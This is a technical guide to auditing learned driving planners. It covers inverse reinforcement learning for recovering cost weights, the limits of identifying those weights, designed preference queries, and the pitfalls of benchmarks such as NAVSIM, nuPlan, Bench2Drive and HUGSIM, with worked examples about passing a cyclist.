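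In their retraining experiments, removing the jerk feature lowered the planner's comfort score only from 0.840 to 0.825, but it lowered the safety score from 0.925 to 0.863 and raised the tailgating measure from 0.015 to 0.029. Jerk sounds like a measure of comfort, but the feature apparently did more for following distance, so a feature's name may reveal little about its effect on the planner.

### Fitting a cost function to the planner's choices

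Where there are no usable weights, the auditor can apply inverse reinforcement learning with the planner in the place of the human driver. The maximum-entropy method gives each candidate a probability:

P(τᵢ) = exp(−β J(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−β J(τⱼ))

τᵢ is one candidate, and J(τᵢ) is its cost. The cost is a weighted sum of terms, and the auditor wants to estimate the weights. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidates for the scene, so the probabilities add to 1. The parameter β measures how reliably the planner chooses the lowest-cost candidate. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the lowest-cost candidate becomes almost certain.

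Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a distribution over paths whose average term values match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference beyond what the match requires. Their version omits β because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight.

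With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities for the three cyclist plans:

| Plan | Cost with clearance weight 10 | Probability | Cost with clearance weight 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 6 | 4% | 6 | 1% |
| B: pass over the line | 2.8 | 95% | 2.8 | 20% |
| C: pass within the lane | 7 | 1% | 1.4 | 80% |

If the planner took plan B, a clearance weight of 10 explains the choice nearly five times as well as a weight of 2. Fitting means adjusting the weights to maximise the sum, over all scenes, of the logarithm of the chosen plan's probability. The direction of each adjustment has a simple meaning:

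change in fit per unit of weight = term's average under the model − term's value in the chosen plan

With a clearance weight of 2, the model predicts an average shortfall of 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 m. The planner's choice has no shortfall, so the fit raises the weight. When the cost is a weighted sum, this search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

An audit by this method has five steps:

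1. Collect scenes, with the candidates and the chosen plan for each.
2. Compute every term of the written objective for every candidate, along with other terms to which the planner might respond.
3. Fit the weights on some of the scenes.
4. On the remaining scenes, count how often the fitted cost picks the plan that the planner picked, and compare this with a simple rule such as "take the fastest plan".
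5. Hold one weight at a series of values, refit the others each time, and report the range over which the predictions stay about equally good.

If the planner always takes its lowest-cost candidate, the weights fitted at step 3 can grow without limit, because once they predict every choice correctly, scaling them all up makes the predictions more confident and improves the fit. The usual fix is a small penalty on large weights, which Wulfmeier and colleagues include in their version of the method. Since only the ratios matter, the auditor should then divide all the weights by the delay weight, which expresses each one in seconds. Ziebart and colleagues did this with the costs they had learned from taxi drivers and found, for example, a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment on a route.

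The choice of candidates can also bias the fit. DriveIRL has a safety filter that removes unsafe trajectories before the network scores the rest. If the auditor leaves the removed trajectories in the data, the fit will credit the network with avoiding them, but if the auditor takes them out, the fit can't show how the network would have rated them. Near-duplicates also distort the fit, so the auditor should thin them out. Ten copies of plan A, for example, would lower plan B's probability from 95% to 70% under the written weights.

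An auditor who can read the planner's score for each candidate should fit those scores directly. A scene with 100 candidates then gives 99 score differences, rather than only showing which candidate the planner chose.

A brief literature search found no study that fits a cost function to a trained driving planner and reports how well it predicts the planner's choices on held-out scenes. The published work fits cost functions to human drivers, as in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) and *Driving with Style* (2019). The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect. They learned 22 kinds of road and turn cost from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, using a fifth of the trips, and tested the result on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance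 with the real one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, so the learned costs improved the match by only seven percentage points.

A planner should be easier to study than a taxi driver, because an auditor can run it thousands of times on the same scene. It is unknown whether a few named terms can describe a large network's choices. An auditor could test this by first trying the method on a planner with adjustable reward weights, such as the policy by Rowe and colleagues, and checking that the fit changes when the weights do. If it doesn't, the car's behaviour in simulation will usually show whether the new weights had no effect on the policy or the method failed to detect the effect.

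### Why many objectives fit the same choices

Even a fit that predicts every choice may have found the wrong weights. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for a reward that depends only on the situation the car is in:

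Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the situations s′ that could follow situation s. P is the probability of each s′, a* is the action the policy takes, a is any other action, and V is the total future reward from s′ onwards. In words, no other action may lead to a better expected future.

The condition is an inequality, so many rewards satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This gives a single answer, but one that depends partly on the selection rule. For example, every clearance weight above 4 explains the choice of plan B, but a rule that favours wide separation would push the estimate towards the highest weight the auditor allows.

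Reward shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the following addition to a reward never changes which policy is best:

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and γ is the discount on future rewards. They also proved that no other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, is safe in every environment. Suppose Φ is 3 when the car is beside the cyclist and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. The shaped reward then includes a bonus of 3 for drawing level with her and a penalty of 3 for leaving her side. An auditor who noticed only the bonus might conclude that the planner seeks out cyclists, although the bonus and penalty cancel over a complete pass. They don't cancel in a four-second plan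 that ends beside her, so fits that compare whole plans using named terms are less prone to this problem than fits that assign a reward to every step.

One might hope that a planner with some randomness would give more away. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the ambiguity remains even if the auditor knows exactly how often such a planner takes each action in each situation. For any function v whatever, this reward reproduces the planner's behaviour:

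f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the planner takes action a in situation s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to situation s′, and λ sets how random the planner's choices are. The function v is the planner's expected future reward (including a bonus for randomness), which cannot be determined from its behaviour. For example, with 1,000 situations and three actions in each, there are 3,000 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so there are only 2,000 independent numbers to find them from, which leaves 1,000 rewards free.

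Cao and colleagues also prove that the combined behaviour of two planners with sufficiently different discount rates or dynamics either determines a shared reward up to an added constant or can't be explained by any single reward. If a planner searches for low-cost plans using a model of the car, an auditor could apply this result by weakening the brakes in the model and recording the planner's new choices. This wouldn't work on a fixed network trained with one set of brakes, because it can't work out the best plan for another. The settings also need to differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the measured probabilities become large errors in the reward.

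Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved what each kind of evidence leaves open, assuming unlimited data:

| What the auditor observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The exact total reward of each trajectory | Shaping |
| How often a noisy planner takes each action | Shaping; how a cost divides among chance outcomes |
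| Which actions are optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often one trajectory beats another, if close contests are the least predictable | Shaping |
| Which trajectory wins, without noise | Shaping, the overall scale and possibly more |

When the evidence comes from driving, every row also leaves the reward undetermined for situations the car can't reach. The entry about chance outcomes matters for safety. Suppose a cyclist swerves in one of every hundred close passes. A cost of 1 for every close pass and a cost of 100 for each swerve have the same average, so they predict the same behaviour. On a road where cyclists swerve in five of every hundred close passes, the averages are 1 and 5, so the two costs can predict different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If a reward can depend on what happens after an action, one that fits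 the planner perfectly in one environment can imply any preference at all in a second environment, wherever the chances of each outcome are different.

More recordings of the same kind don't remove these ambiguities. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for how accurately finite data can recover a reward, but it first has to pick one reward from all those that fit.

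The most common gap in an audit is a weight that the recordings cannot determine because its cost term does not differ between the candidates for a scene. Suppose that no candidate in the recordings passes the cyclist too closely. The clearance term is then zero for all of them, so its weight has no effect. With only plans A and B to choose from, the costs are 6 and 2.8 whether the clearance weight is 2 or 10, and the formula gives plan B a probability of 96% in both cases. More scenes like this would not help distinguish the two weights. The weight also has no effect on the probabilities if every candidate has an equal shortfall, because the term then adds the same amount to every cost. Before fitting anything, the auditor should check how often each term differs between candidates for the same scene, and report a weight as unknown if its term almost never does.

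### Designing choices that reveal the rate

The auditor can fix this by giving the planner choices in which the term varies. In a paired-trajectory query, the auditor gives the scorer two complete trajectories for the same scene and records which one it rates higher. The auditor then holds one trajectory fixed and worsens a single term of the other, step by step, until the preference switches, at which point the two costs are equal.

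Take plan B as the fixed trajectory, with its cost of 2.8, and a version of plan C whose only fault is a clearance shortfall of x metres. The switch comes where:

clearance weight × x = 2.8

A planner with a clearance weight of 10 switches to plan B at a shortfall of 0.28 m. A planner with a weight of 2 keeps squeezing past until the shortfall reaches 1.4 m, which leaves only 10 cm of the required 1.5 m clearance. The recordings couldn't separate these two weights, but the shortfalls at which the planners switch differ by more than a metre.

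The auditor can start with steps of 10 cm and then repeatedly halve the interval in which the switch occurs. If the switch lies between 0.2 and 0.3 m, three halvings can narrow it to between 0.275 and 0.2875 m, which puts the clearance weight between 9.7 and 10.2. These figures assume a line-crossing weight of 4, because the query measures only the ratio of the two weights. If the planner's line-crossing weight is actually 8, a switch at 0.28 m means a clearance weight of 20.

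This exchange rate needs checking because the calculation assumes that costs rise in proportion to each term. A second query can halve the line crossing to 0.35 m, which costs 1.4. If the clearance cost is proportional, the planner would then switch at half the earlier shortfall, 0.14 m. If the planner penalises the square of the shortfall, as the Uber planner does for intrusions on its safety margin, it would switch at 0.20 m.

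The auditor can also compare three terms in pairs. Under the written weights, a metre of shortfall is worth 2.5 m of line crossing, and a metre of line crossing is worth 4 seconds, so a metre of shortfall must be worth 10 seconds. If a direct query comparing shortfall with time gives 5 seconds, no fixed weighted sum describes the planner, and the auditor should report the three rates separately.

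Some planners choose partly at random, so the auditor has to repeat each query and look for the point where the planner picks both options equally often. With β = 1 and the written weights, the planner would pick the close pass 73% of the time at a shortfall of 0.18 m, 50% at 0.28 m and 27% at 0.38 m. A sharper change would indicate a larger β. The gradual change gives the auditor extra information, which is why noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than noise-free ones in the results of Skalse and colleagues. A single noise-free comparison only ranks the two options, so the auditor has to vary a term in small steps to get a magnitude.

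Output access makes the design harder because the auditor can change only the scene. Moving the cyclist further into the road changes the clearance, but each 10 cm also pushes plan B another 10 cm over the line. With weights of 10 and 4, plan B has a lower cost than plan C at every position, and with weights of 2 and 4, plan C always has the lower cost, so the planner never switches between them in either case.

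A barrier along the centre line rules out plan B, so the car must either squeeze past or wait. If the road widens far enough ahead that waiting adds 2 seconds, the car should switch from squeezing past to waiting at a clearance shortfall of 0.2 m if the clearance weight is 10, or 1 m if the weight is 2. The wider stretch must fall within the planning horizon of a few seconds, or the planner can't account for the wait being short.

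### Monotonicity and consistency

Halving the interval works only if the planner's preference switches just once within it, so the auditor should first check that the planner's preferences are monotonic. Making a trajectory worse on one term, with everything else unchanged, should never improve its score. For clearance, the auditor can score the same pass with gaps from 0 to 1.5 m in 10 cm steps and check whether the score ever falls as the gap widens. The score may stay level beyond the required clearance, since the written clearance term is also flat there.

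A planner can fail this test because of its cost formula or its training. P3 would fail it for speed, because its speed penalty can be higher for a slower pass than for a faster one. Huang and colleagues' collision term always falls with distance, but their five learned features are not guaranteed to, so the total cost could still rise as the gap widens. The auditor should report where each reversal occurs and how large it is. A reversal of 0.01 between gaps of 1.3 and 1.4 m may never change a plan, but no designer would specify a preference for a gap of 0.5 m over one of 0.8 m.

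To check consistency, the auditor measures the same exchange rate on different roads, at different speeds and with different cyclists. If twenty scenes give clearance weights between 9 and 11, one number describes the planner well. But if the weights range from 2 to 15, the average isn't very useful, and the auditor should look for what the low values have in common. Variation isn't necessarily a fault. Huang and colleagues' planner changes its weights between scenes by design, and requiring more clearance at higher speed is sensible. However, the developer would need to explain a lower rate at dusk, or for cyclists on one kind of road.

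A stricter test is to mirror a scene, along with its map and traffic rules, and check that the planner makes the same trade-off, since mirroring doesn't change which trade-off is right. Another is to add a third trajectory that is clearly worse than the first two. Adding it shouldn't reverse the planner's preference between them, but it might if the scorer processes all the candidates together.

### When a test trajectory is too artificial

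A scorer's ratings are only meaningful for trajectories similar to those it learned from, and a hand-made trajectory can easily fall outside that range. The range can be narrow, as in DriveIRL, whose generator produces constant accelerations between −5.0 and 1.5 m/s² and makes every candidate return to the route. Phan-Minh and colleagues also left out recordings in which the car changed lanes or strayed far from its lane. A plan that crosses the centre line by 0.7 m is probably unlike anything in the scorer's training data, so its rating of plan B might be poor evidence of how it weighs line crossing.

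The auditor should compare each test trajectory with the planner's own candidates on speed, acceleration, curvature and distance from the lane centre. These values should be checked together, because a combination can be unusual even when each value is ordinary. For example, editing only one term can produce a path that moves 1.4 m towards the cyclist with no more sideways acceleration than a straight path, which doesn't correspond to any real manoeuvre. It is safer to start from one of the planner's candidates, change it a little at a time, and recompute all the terms after each change. If the scorer predicts sub-scores, the auditor can also compute the correct values for the test trajectories and measure the prediction errors. If these errors are much larger than on the planner's own candidates, the switching points found with those trajectories aren't reliable.

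A query outside the training range can still expose a weakness that matters if the developer later gives the planner a new trajectory generator. For the current planner, a switch between two candidates that it generated itself is better evidence. The auditor can look for such a switch by changing the scene, as with the barrier, and compare the point where it occurs with the switching point from the paired queries. If the two points differ, the auditor should report the one from the planner's own candidates, because the car will choose among those candidates on the road.

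## Testing plans in recorded and simulated traffic

Exchange rates show how a planner trades one term against another when they conflict. To learn whether its driving satisfies the written terms, the auditor has to put it in traffic and score the result. The traffic can be a recording that the plan never affects, a recording through which the car moves for a few seconds, or a simulation in which the car drives until it arrives or crashes. Longer simulations reveal more faults, but they take more computation, and their results depend more on the programmed behavior of the other road users.

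### Comparing plans with a recording

An open-loop test needs no simulator, so the auditor can score plans for thousands of recorded scenes with little compute and get the same result every time. The auditor can also use it to compute many terms of a written objective, including overlap with recorded road users, passing clearance and jerk.

Many publications instead report the L2 error, the straight-line distance between the planned position and the human driver's, averaged over the first three seconds. Suppose the car comes up behind the cyclist at 10 m/s, and the recorded driver overtakes with full clearance, covering 30 m in three seconds. A plan that passes her 0.7 m too close is never more than 0.7 m from the recording. A plan that slows down behind her covers only 20 m and ends about 10 m from the recorded position, so it has a much larger error than the dangerous plan.

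Differences in speed therefore dominate the measure, and a planner can often predict speed without perceiving the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the car's own speed and past path, with no camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners with full perception and cut the average L2 error by about 20%. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) dropped the past path and used only speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command. Their network had an average L2 error of 0.35 m, compared with 0.46 m for a version of UniAD whose planner also received the car's motion. Both collided in 0.37% of cases. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, so even a rule that kept the car going straight at its current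 speed had an average error of 0.83 m.

Li and colleagues also tampered with the inputs of VAD, a planner that drives from camera images:

| Input to VAD | Average L2 error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

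With blank cameras, VAD detected nothing, yet its error rose by only 9 cm. A false speed input made its plans much worse even though the cameras still worked. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports the same weakness in VAD, whose error rose by more than 800% when the speed input was set to zero. The last row of the table also shows why one cost term is never enough, because a planner given a speed of zero plans to stay put and so gets the best road-edge figure of the four.

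An auditor can repeat this test on any planner that takes the car's speed as an input. If blanking the cameras barely changes the plans, a good open-loop score is weak evidence of how the planner responds to a cyclist. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which releases an open driving policy with its training recipe, describes how a planner that has learned to keep its current speed brakes too late on the road when the car ahead slows down.

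Averages over all scenes can hide improvements too. When Li and colleagues added map recognition to a simple camera planner, its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Improving one term can also worsen another. UniAD's optional last step, which pushes the plan away from other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

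Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the L2 errors of seven planners with their closed-loop driving scores. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only seven planners. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score.

### One planner, two collision rates

Collision counts depend on the code that computes them, though they seem harder to dispute than distances. For *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (November 2026), Look wrote sixteen planners with explicit costs and ran them on the objects that UniAD's perception detected in nuScenes. One of them samples smooth trajectories around a line along the road and selects the one with the lowest cost.

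| Collision test | Hand-written planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|
| True outline of the car, checked at every step | 0.14% | 0.53% |
| Coarse box that ignores the car's heading | 0.75% | 0.28% |

Both rows cover the same plans. The hand-written planner looks almost four times as safe as UniAD's under the strict test but less than half as safe under the coarse one, which UniAD's developers used. Most of the hand-written planner's extra collisions under the coarse test came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the test put the car's box in the wrong place.

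The two sets of code also define the L2 error differently. One takes the error at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the other averages it up to each of those times, so the same planner has an error of 0.735 m or 0.430 m. An auditor should publish the outline, time step and grid size with any collision rate, and check individual scenes before believing a difference between planners.

### Four seconds in recorded traffic

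NAVSIM simulates the car following its plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The auditor can then score a plan that differs from the human driver's without treating the difference itself as a fault. The test takes little compute because each scene needs only one plan.

NAVSIM's score predicts closed-loop results much better than L2 error does. Across eight planners with published scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks. Some planners still ranked differently. SafeDrive, for example, came third on NAVSIM, with the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision results of the eight, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalty for driving too slowly, but they also say that the scores they compared follow a version of the rules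 that leaves this penalty out of the total, so the cause remains unclear.

Among the separate terms, progress had the highest correlation with the Bench2Drive score, at 0.83, and collisions the lowest, at 0.45. The eight planners' collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, and such small variation can lower the correlation. The Bench2Drive score also rewards completing the route. The correlations therefore don't show that collisions matter less than progress.

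The recorded traffic in NAVSIM can't respond to the car. If a plan cuts in ahead of another vehicle, that vehicle carries on as though the lane were empty, and the test may report a collision that a real driver would have avoided by braking. Similarly, a recorded cyclist rides straight on even if the plan passes close enough to frighten a real one. NAVSIM scores only four seconds of driving, so a car that has pulled out to overtake a cyclist may still be on the wrong side of the road when the scoring stops. It also can't show how small errors build up from one plan to the next, as they did in the closed-loop turns that Gao and colleagues tested.

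### Closed-loop tests with labelled objects

nuPlan's closed-loop scenarios last 15 seconds, and the car keeps replanning from wherever its earlier plans have taken it. The planner receives labelled objects and a map instead of camera images, so perception errors can't cause its failures. This suits an audit of the planner alone, but it leaves out networks that need images. Karnchanachari and colleagues sorted nuPlan's recordings into 73 types of scenario, which lets an auditor report unprotected turns or pedestrian crossings separately.

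nuPlan offers the auditor two kinds of traffic. In the first, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the second, vehicles follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead, using a standard car-following formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered them too hard to model. nuPlan can therefore measure how closely the car passes a cyclist, but not how the cyclist would react.

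Choosing replayed or reactive traffic can change which planner scores higher. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, lists results on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. In replayed traffic, the learned Diffusion Planner scored 76.0 and the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 65.1. In reactive traffic, Diffusion Planner fell to 69.2 and PDM-Closed rose to 75.2.

### Closed-loop tests with camera images

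Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated graphics. The routes cover 44 kinds of interaction with other road users, who react to the car. The planner makes many plans on each route, so errors can accumulate and the car has to recover from bad situations. According to Wang and colleagues, a full run takes hours per planner and results vary considerably between runs, so the auditor should run the benchmark more than once.

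The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for each fault. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5. Under one version of the rules, driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7 each time, so two slow spells (0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian. The other version reports slowness separately and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the first version and 73.9 under the second.

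HUGSIM builds its scenes from real drives. It reconstructs streets from four driving datasets in three dimensions, renders what the cameras would see from the car's current position, and inserts other cars. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the make-up of its 436 scenarios:

- 80 easy ones with no inserted car
- 157 medium ones, usually with one car at constant speed
- 96 hard ones with more obstruction and some attackers
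- 103 extreme ones, in which several cars try to intercept the ego vehicle

This is the only one of these tests that combines near-photographic images with a car that keeps driving, but it is slow. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rendering images during training would be about 6,000 times slower than simulating object positions alone.

HUGSIM's score multiplies route completion by the average quality of the driving at each step. A run ends at the first collision, so a crash near the start leaves the score near zero because the car has completed so little of the route. *MORE* (2026) explains that the simulator treats 90% of the route's waypoints as full completion. A car that hits something in the last tenth of the route loses points only for the few steps around the crash, so an auditor has to count collisions separately.

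HUGSIM's score also ignores driving direction and is based mostly on the planned positions, not the motion that followed. Crossing the centre line to pass a cyclist would not lower the score. The inserted road users are all cars, so HUGSIM doesn't test passing an inserted cyclist.

### Replacing the planner and keeping the perception

Look's study provides a way to tell some planning faults from perception faults in a car that drives from images. Look kept the whole UniAD network frozen, discarded only its final plan, and had a hand-written planner supply another. An auditor can follow the same procedure:

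1. List what the perception produces. UniAD supplies tracked objects with six-second forecasts, the areas it expects vehicles to occupy, and a mask of the drivable road. The replacement also receives the car's own motion and a command to turn or go straight.
2. Write a planner with explicit costs that uses only this information and returns a plan in the original format, which for UniAD is six positions half a second apart.
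3. Tune it on other data. Look used 120 training scenes from nuScenes and copied the settings to HUGSIM unchanged.
4. Run both planners through the same scenarios with the same controller.
5. Compare the runs in pairs. If the original crashes and the replacement finishes the route, the perception was good enough for a safe drive, and the crash counts against the planner.

The sixteen planners combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the motion along it. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* searches a grid for the lowest-cost path around stationary objects, hybrid A* allows only curves the car can steer, and RRT* grows a tree of random samples.

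To plan the motion, the lattice method samples many smooth trajectories and selects the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision. Optimisation adjusts steering and acceleration over three seconds to reduce the total cost. Speed search keeps the path fixed and chooses how fast to follow it. The dynamic window method compares the speeds and turning rates the car can reach within half a second. The lattice and optimisation costs cover comfort, speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the road.

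UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 on HUGSIM. The replacements scored:

| Path | Lattice | Optimisation | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven scored lower, though only six of the gains and two of the losses exceed two standard errors. The best planner gained almost ten points, about seven standard errors, and the runner-up gained nine with the same optimisation on a different kind of path. The top result is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of picking the best of sixteen. All sixteen collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the top two also completed more of the route.

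UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them (17%), the best replacement planner finished the route, and Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the comparison can't show whether perception or planning was at fault. In the other 20, the replacement avoided hitting a car but didn't finish the route.

An auditor could find the cause of more crashes by also running the replacement on the true positions of the other cars. If it then succeeds where it had crashed, perception is the likely cause. Look lists this test as future work.

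The 31 crashes also need checking. Once the two planners choose different speeds, their cameras record different views, and the same perception network can make different errors. The replacement may have finished because it never received the error that led UniAD's planner to crash. To test this, the auditor can save the perception outputs from the seconds before the crash and give the same outputs to both planners. The auditor should also count the runs in which the original finishes and the replacement crashes, since chance differences in timing will reverse some outcomes.

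The best replacement for UniAD's planner gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two drove at nearly equal speeds over the first four seconds, but only 4.0 points where it was much slower. Caution alone therefore does not explain the gain, although the replacement does start more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner.

### Where the replacement gained nothing

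The gain depended heavily on what the inserted car was doing:

| Inserted car | Gain ± standard error | UniAD's planner | Best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 59.3 | 67.4 |
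| Steers at the ego vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 13.9 | 12.9 |

The replacement treats most standing cars as obstacles and plans a path around them. It hit the standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit it in 31. It has no such advantage against a car that steers at the ego vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate the turn, so the collision check misses the danger. In the replacement's largest losses relative to UniAD's planner, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already gone by when the attacker arrived, while the slower replacement was still in the way. The replacement also left the route more often in turns, where UniAD's road mask often missed the branch it needed.

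Some of the gain may come from driving that a written objective would penalise. Look found that, on nuPlan, the searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane and lost points for it. Hybrid A* with optimisation scored 81.6 on nuPlan's standard scenarios in replayed traffic, while the lattice on the mapped route scored 90.0. HUGSIM doesn't penalise cutting through the oncoming lane, and its two best planners both use searched paths. An auditor would need to add a line-crossing penalty to the HUGSIM scoring before concluding that the replacement drives better.

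All of this evidence comes from one network, and other models may have better planners. The procedure also can't be used on a network that outputs only a trajectory, because the replacement planner needs objects and road areas as input.

### Simulated drivers and rendered streets

In HUGSIM's extreme scenarios, which include attacking vehicles, a low score may reflect flaws in the test as well as in the planner. Xiong and colleagues found that some of these scenarios start with vehicles apparently passing through one another, and that attackers sometimes hit the ego vehicle whatever it does. A policy that accelerated straight ahead and never reacted to anything scored 22.7 on this tier. Their own planner, which waits for oncoming cars as a person would, scored only 16.2, so an auditor who favored the higher score would choose the more reckless policy.

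Simulated traffic in nuPlan is polite enough that a planner can score well without ever having to negotiate with another driver. *DriveZero* tried training its policy among vehicles that the policy also controlled, to expose it to more natural interactions, but this helped little on nuPlan. The paper attributes the small gain to the benchmark's traffic following a simple formula.

Replayed traffic can become physically impossible once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. For example, a vehicle that enters the recording late may appear on top of the ego vehicle. In *DriveZero*'s training simulator, a late vehicle enters only if the ego vehicle is within 5 m of its recorded position and about 20 degrees of its recorded heading, and if the entry would not cause a collision. An auditor can use the same kind of check to find collisions that the simulator caused.

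The scored motion may also differ from the motion the car actually drove. Xiong and colleagues rescored HUGSIM runs using the car's actual movement. On one dataset's scenes, ECO, another learned planner, scored 44.6 by actual movement and 32.6 by planned positions. Their own driving policy chooses one action at a time and makes no plan, so for the official score they made one up from the first step followed by a gentle stop. That plan meets the comfort limits by design, so its comfort marks are meaningless.

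Two checks help the auditor judge how realistic the simulator is. The auditor can replay the human driver's recorded path through the simulator, where any collision suggests a fault in the simulated traffic or the scoring code. The auditor can also give the planner a real camera frame and a rendered frame of the same moment, then compare the two plans. If they differ by half a metre, a clearance shortfall of 30 cm in simulation is weak evidence of a fault in the planner.

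Neither check shows that simulator scores predict behaviour on the road. *DriveZero* describes running its object-based policy on a small fleet in dense city traffic, but it provides a video of this rather than a comparison with its simulator results.

### Current scores, term by term

The leading camera planners of 2026 score at about the level of recorded human drivers on NAVSIM's first version, where the humans get 94.8:

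| Planner | NAVSIM, first version | Time-to-collision passes | NAVSIM, second version | HUGSIM, 345 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraTransfer++ | 95.5 | 92.2% | 59.4 | 51.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 97.3% | 57.1 | 46.6 |
| DrivoR-Scale | 94.6 | 96.9% | 54.6 | 38.1 |

TerraTransfer++ is marginally the best in the first column. In the second, it fails the time-to-collision test in 7.8% of scenes, compared with 2.7% for DriveZero-Scale, so it comes dangerously close to other road users nearly three times as often. It also had an advantage on HUGSIM because Xiong and colleagues trained it on 300,000 images rendered from HUGSIM's test scenes, while DriveZero-Scale had no training on HUGSIM.

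SparseDriveV2 has the highest Bench2Drive driving score that Wang and colleagues list, 89.2, and completed 70.0% of routes without a fault. DiffRefiner scored lower, at 87.1, but completed 71.4% of routes without a fault. On nuPlan's standard scenarios, the policy that DriveZero learned from scored 95.2 in replayed traffic and 94.3 in reactive traffic, but it takes exact object positions as input.

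HUGSIM totals are hard to compare between publications. UniAD scores between 25.7 and 34.5, depending on the simulator version and scenario set. *Latent-WAM++*, which scores 30.1, weights its average by the number of scenarios in each tier, whereas Look gives every tier and source dataset equal weight. DriveZero-Scale's published score of 46.6 would rise to 48.7 if its four tiers counted equally.

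Scores for each difficulty tier are more informative than the overall score. On the same 436 scenarios, the learned planner WA-JEPA beats Look's best replacement overall, by 44.9 to 41.8. It leads by 79.8 to 71.0 in the easy tier, but the replacement leads by 34.8 to 30.6 in the hard tier. Someone who wants a planner that copes with obstructive traffic would therefore choose the replacement, despite its lower overall score.

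An auditor should therefore publish a table with a row for each kind of scenario, a column for each term, and the number of scenarios in each row. All the scores should come from the same trained weights. KE:SAI tested one policy on six benchmarks without changing it, and notes that earlier fully open models either covered a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each.

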